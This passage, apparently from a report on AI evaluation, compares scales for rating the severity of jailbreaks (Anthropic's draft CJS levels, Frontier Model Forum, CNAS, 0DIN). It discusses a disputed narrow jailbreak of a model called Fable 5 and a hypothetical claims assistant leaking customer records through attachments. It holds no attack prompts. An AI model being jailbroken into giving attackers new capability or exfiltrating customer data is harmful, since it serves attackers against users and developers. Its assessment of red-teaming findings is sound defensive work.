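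After the episode, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. Jailbreaks are scored on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to turn into a working attack, and how easy they are to find. If the first score is zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower.

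A rating on this scale needs a date, as a pass does, because it can change with time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw would have rated highly at that time. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today, because ordinary scanners now detect the flaw.

The Frontier Model Forum's draft is similar. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the draft scores jailbreaks on capability gain, scope, and ease of discovery and deployment. It also reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then. A score of zero means that the developer should still deal with the jailbreak, but through ordinary procedures. CNAS proposed its own four factors in June. One of them,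 depth, is whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task carried out by an agent.

| Scale | What it considers | Effect if weaker models can already do the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0DIN | Vendors, models, subjects, accuracy | None |
| CNAS | Universality, depth, danger of the content, spread | Lowers one factor of four |
| Anthropic's draft | Capability gain, breadth, ease of use, ease of discovery | CJS-0 |
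| Frontier Model Forum | The same four, under similar names | Zero for capability gain |

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, its scale would rate Amazon's finding CJS-0. It's awkward that Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute and that the scale supports its side. But the scale lets people test the disputed point, which is whether attackers could already do this with other tools. CNAS wants government bodies to reproduce reported jailbreaks and try them on other models, which would be more convincing than a developer's own comparison.

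To tell whether the earlier assessment had failed, the reader has to compare the later jailbreak with the pass criterion, because even an agreed severity rating wouldn't show this. Fable 5's testers had reported no universal jailbreak, and a narrow one doesn't contradict that. The government seems to have applied a stricter standard after launch, under which one narrow jailbreak was enough to withdraw the model. The earlier test results gave no reason to think Fable 5 could meet that standard.

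The same comparison works for the claims assistant. If the payment service makes a single payment of 600 euros, the pass on criterion A was wrong or has expired, even though the loss is small. One disclosure in the first month is compatible with criterion B, which allows a rate of up to 1%. If the insurer starts accepting attachments without testing them, and someone uses one to extract a thousand customers' records, the break is severe but doesn't contradict any of the three passes.
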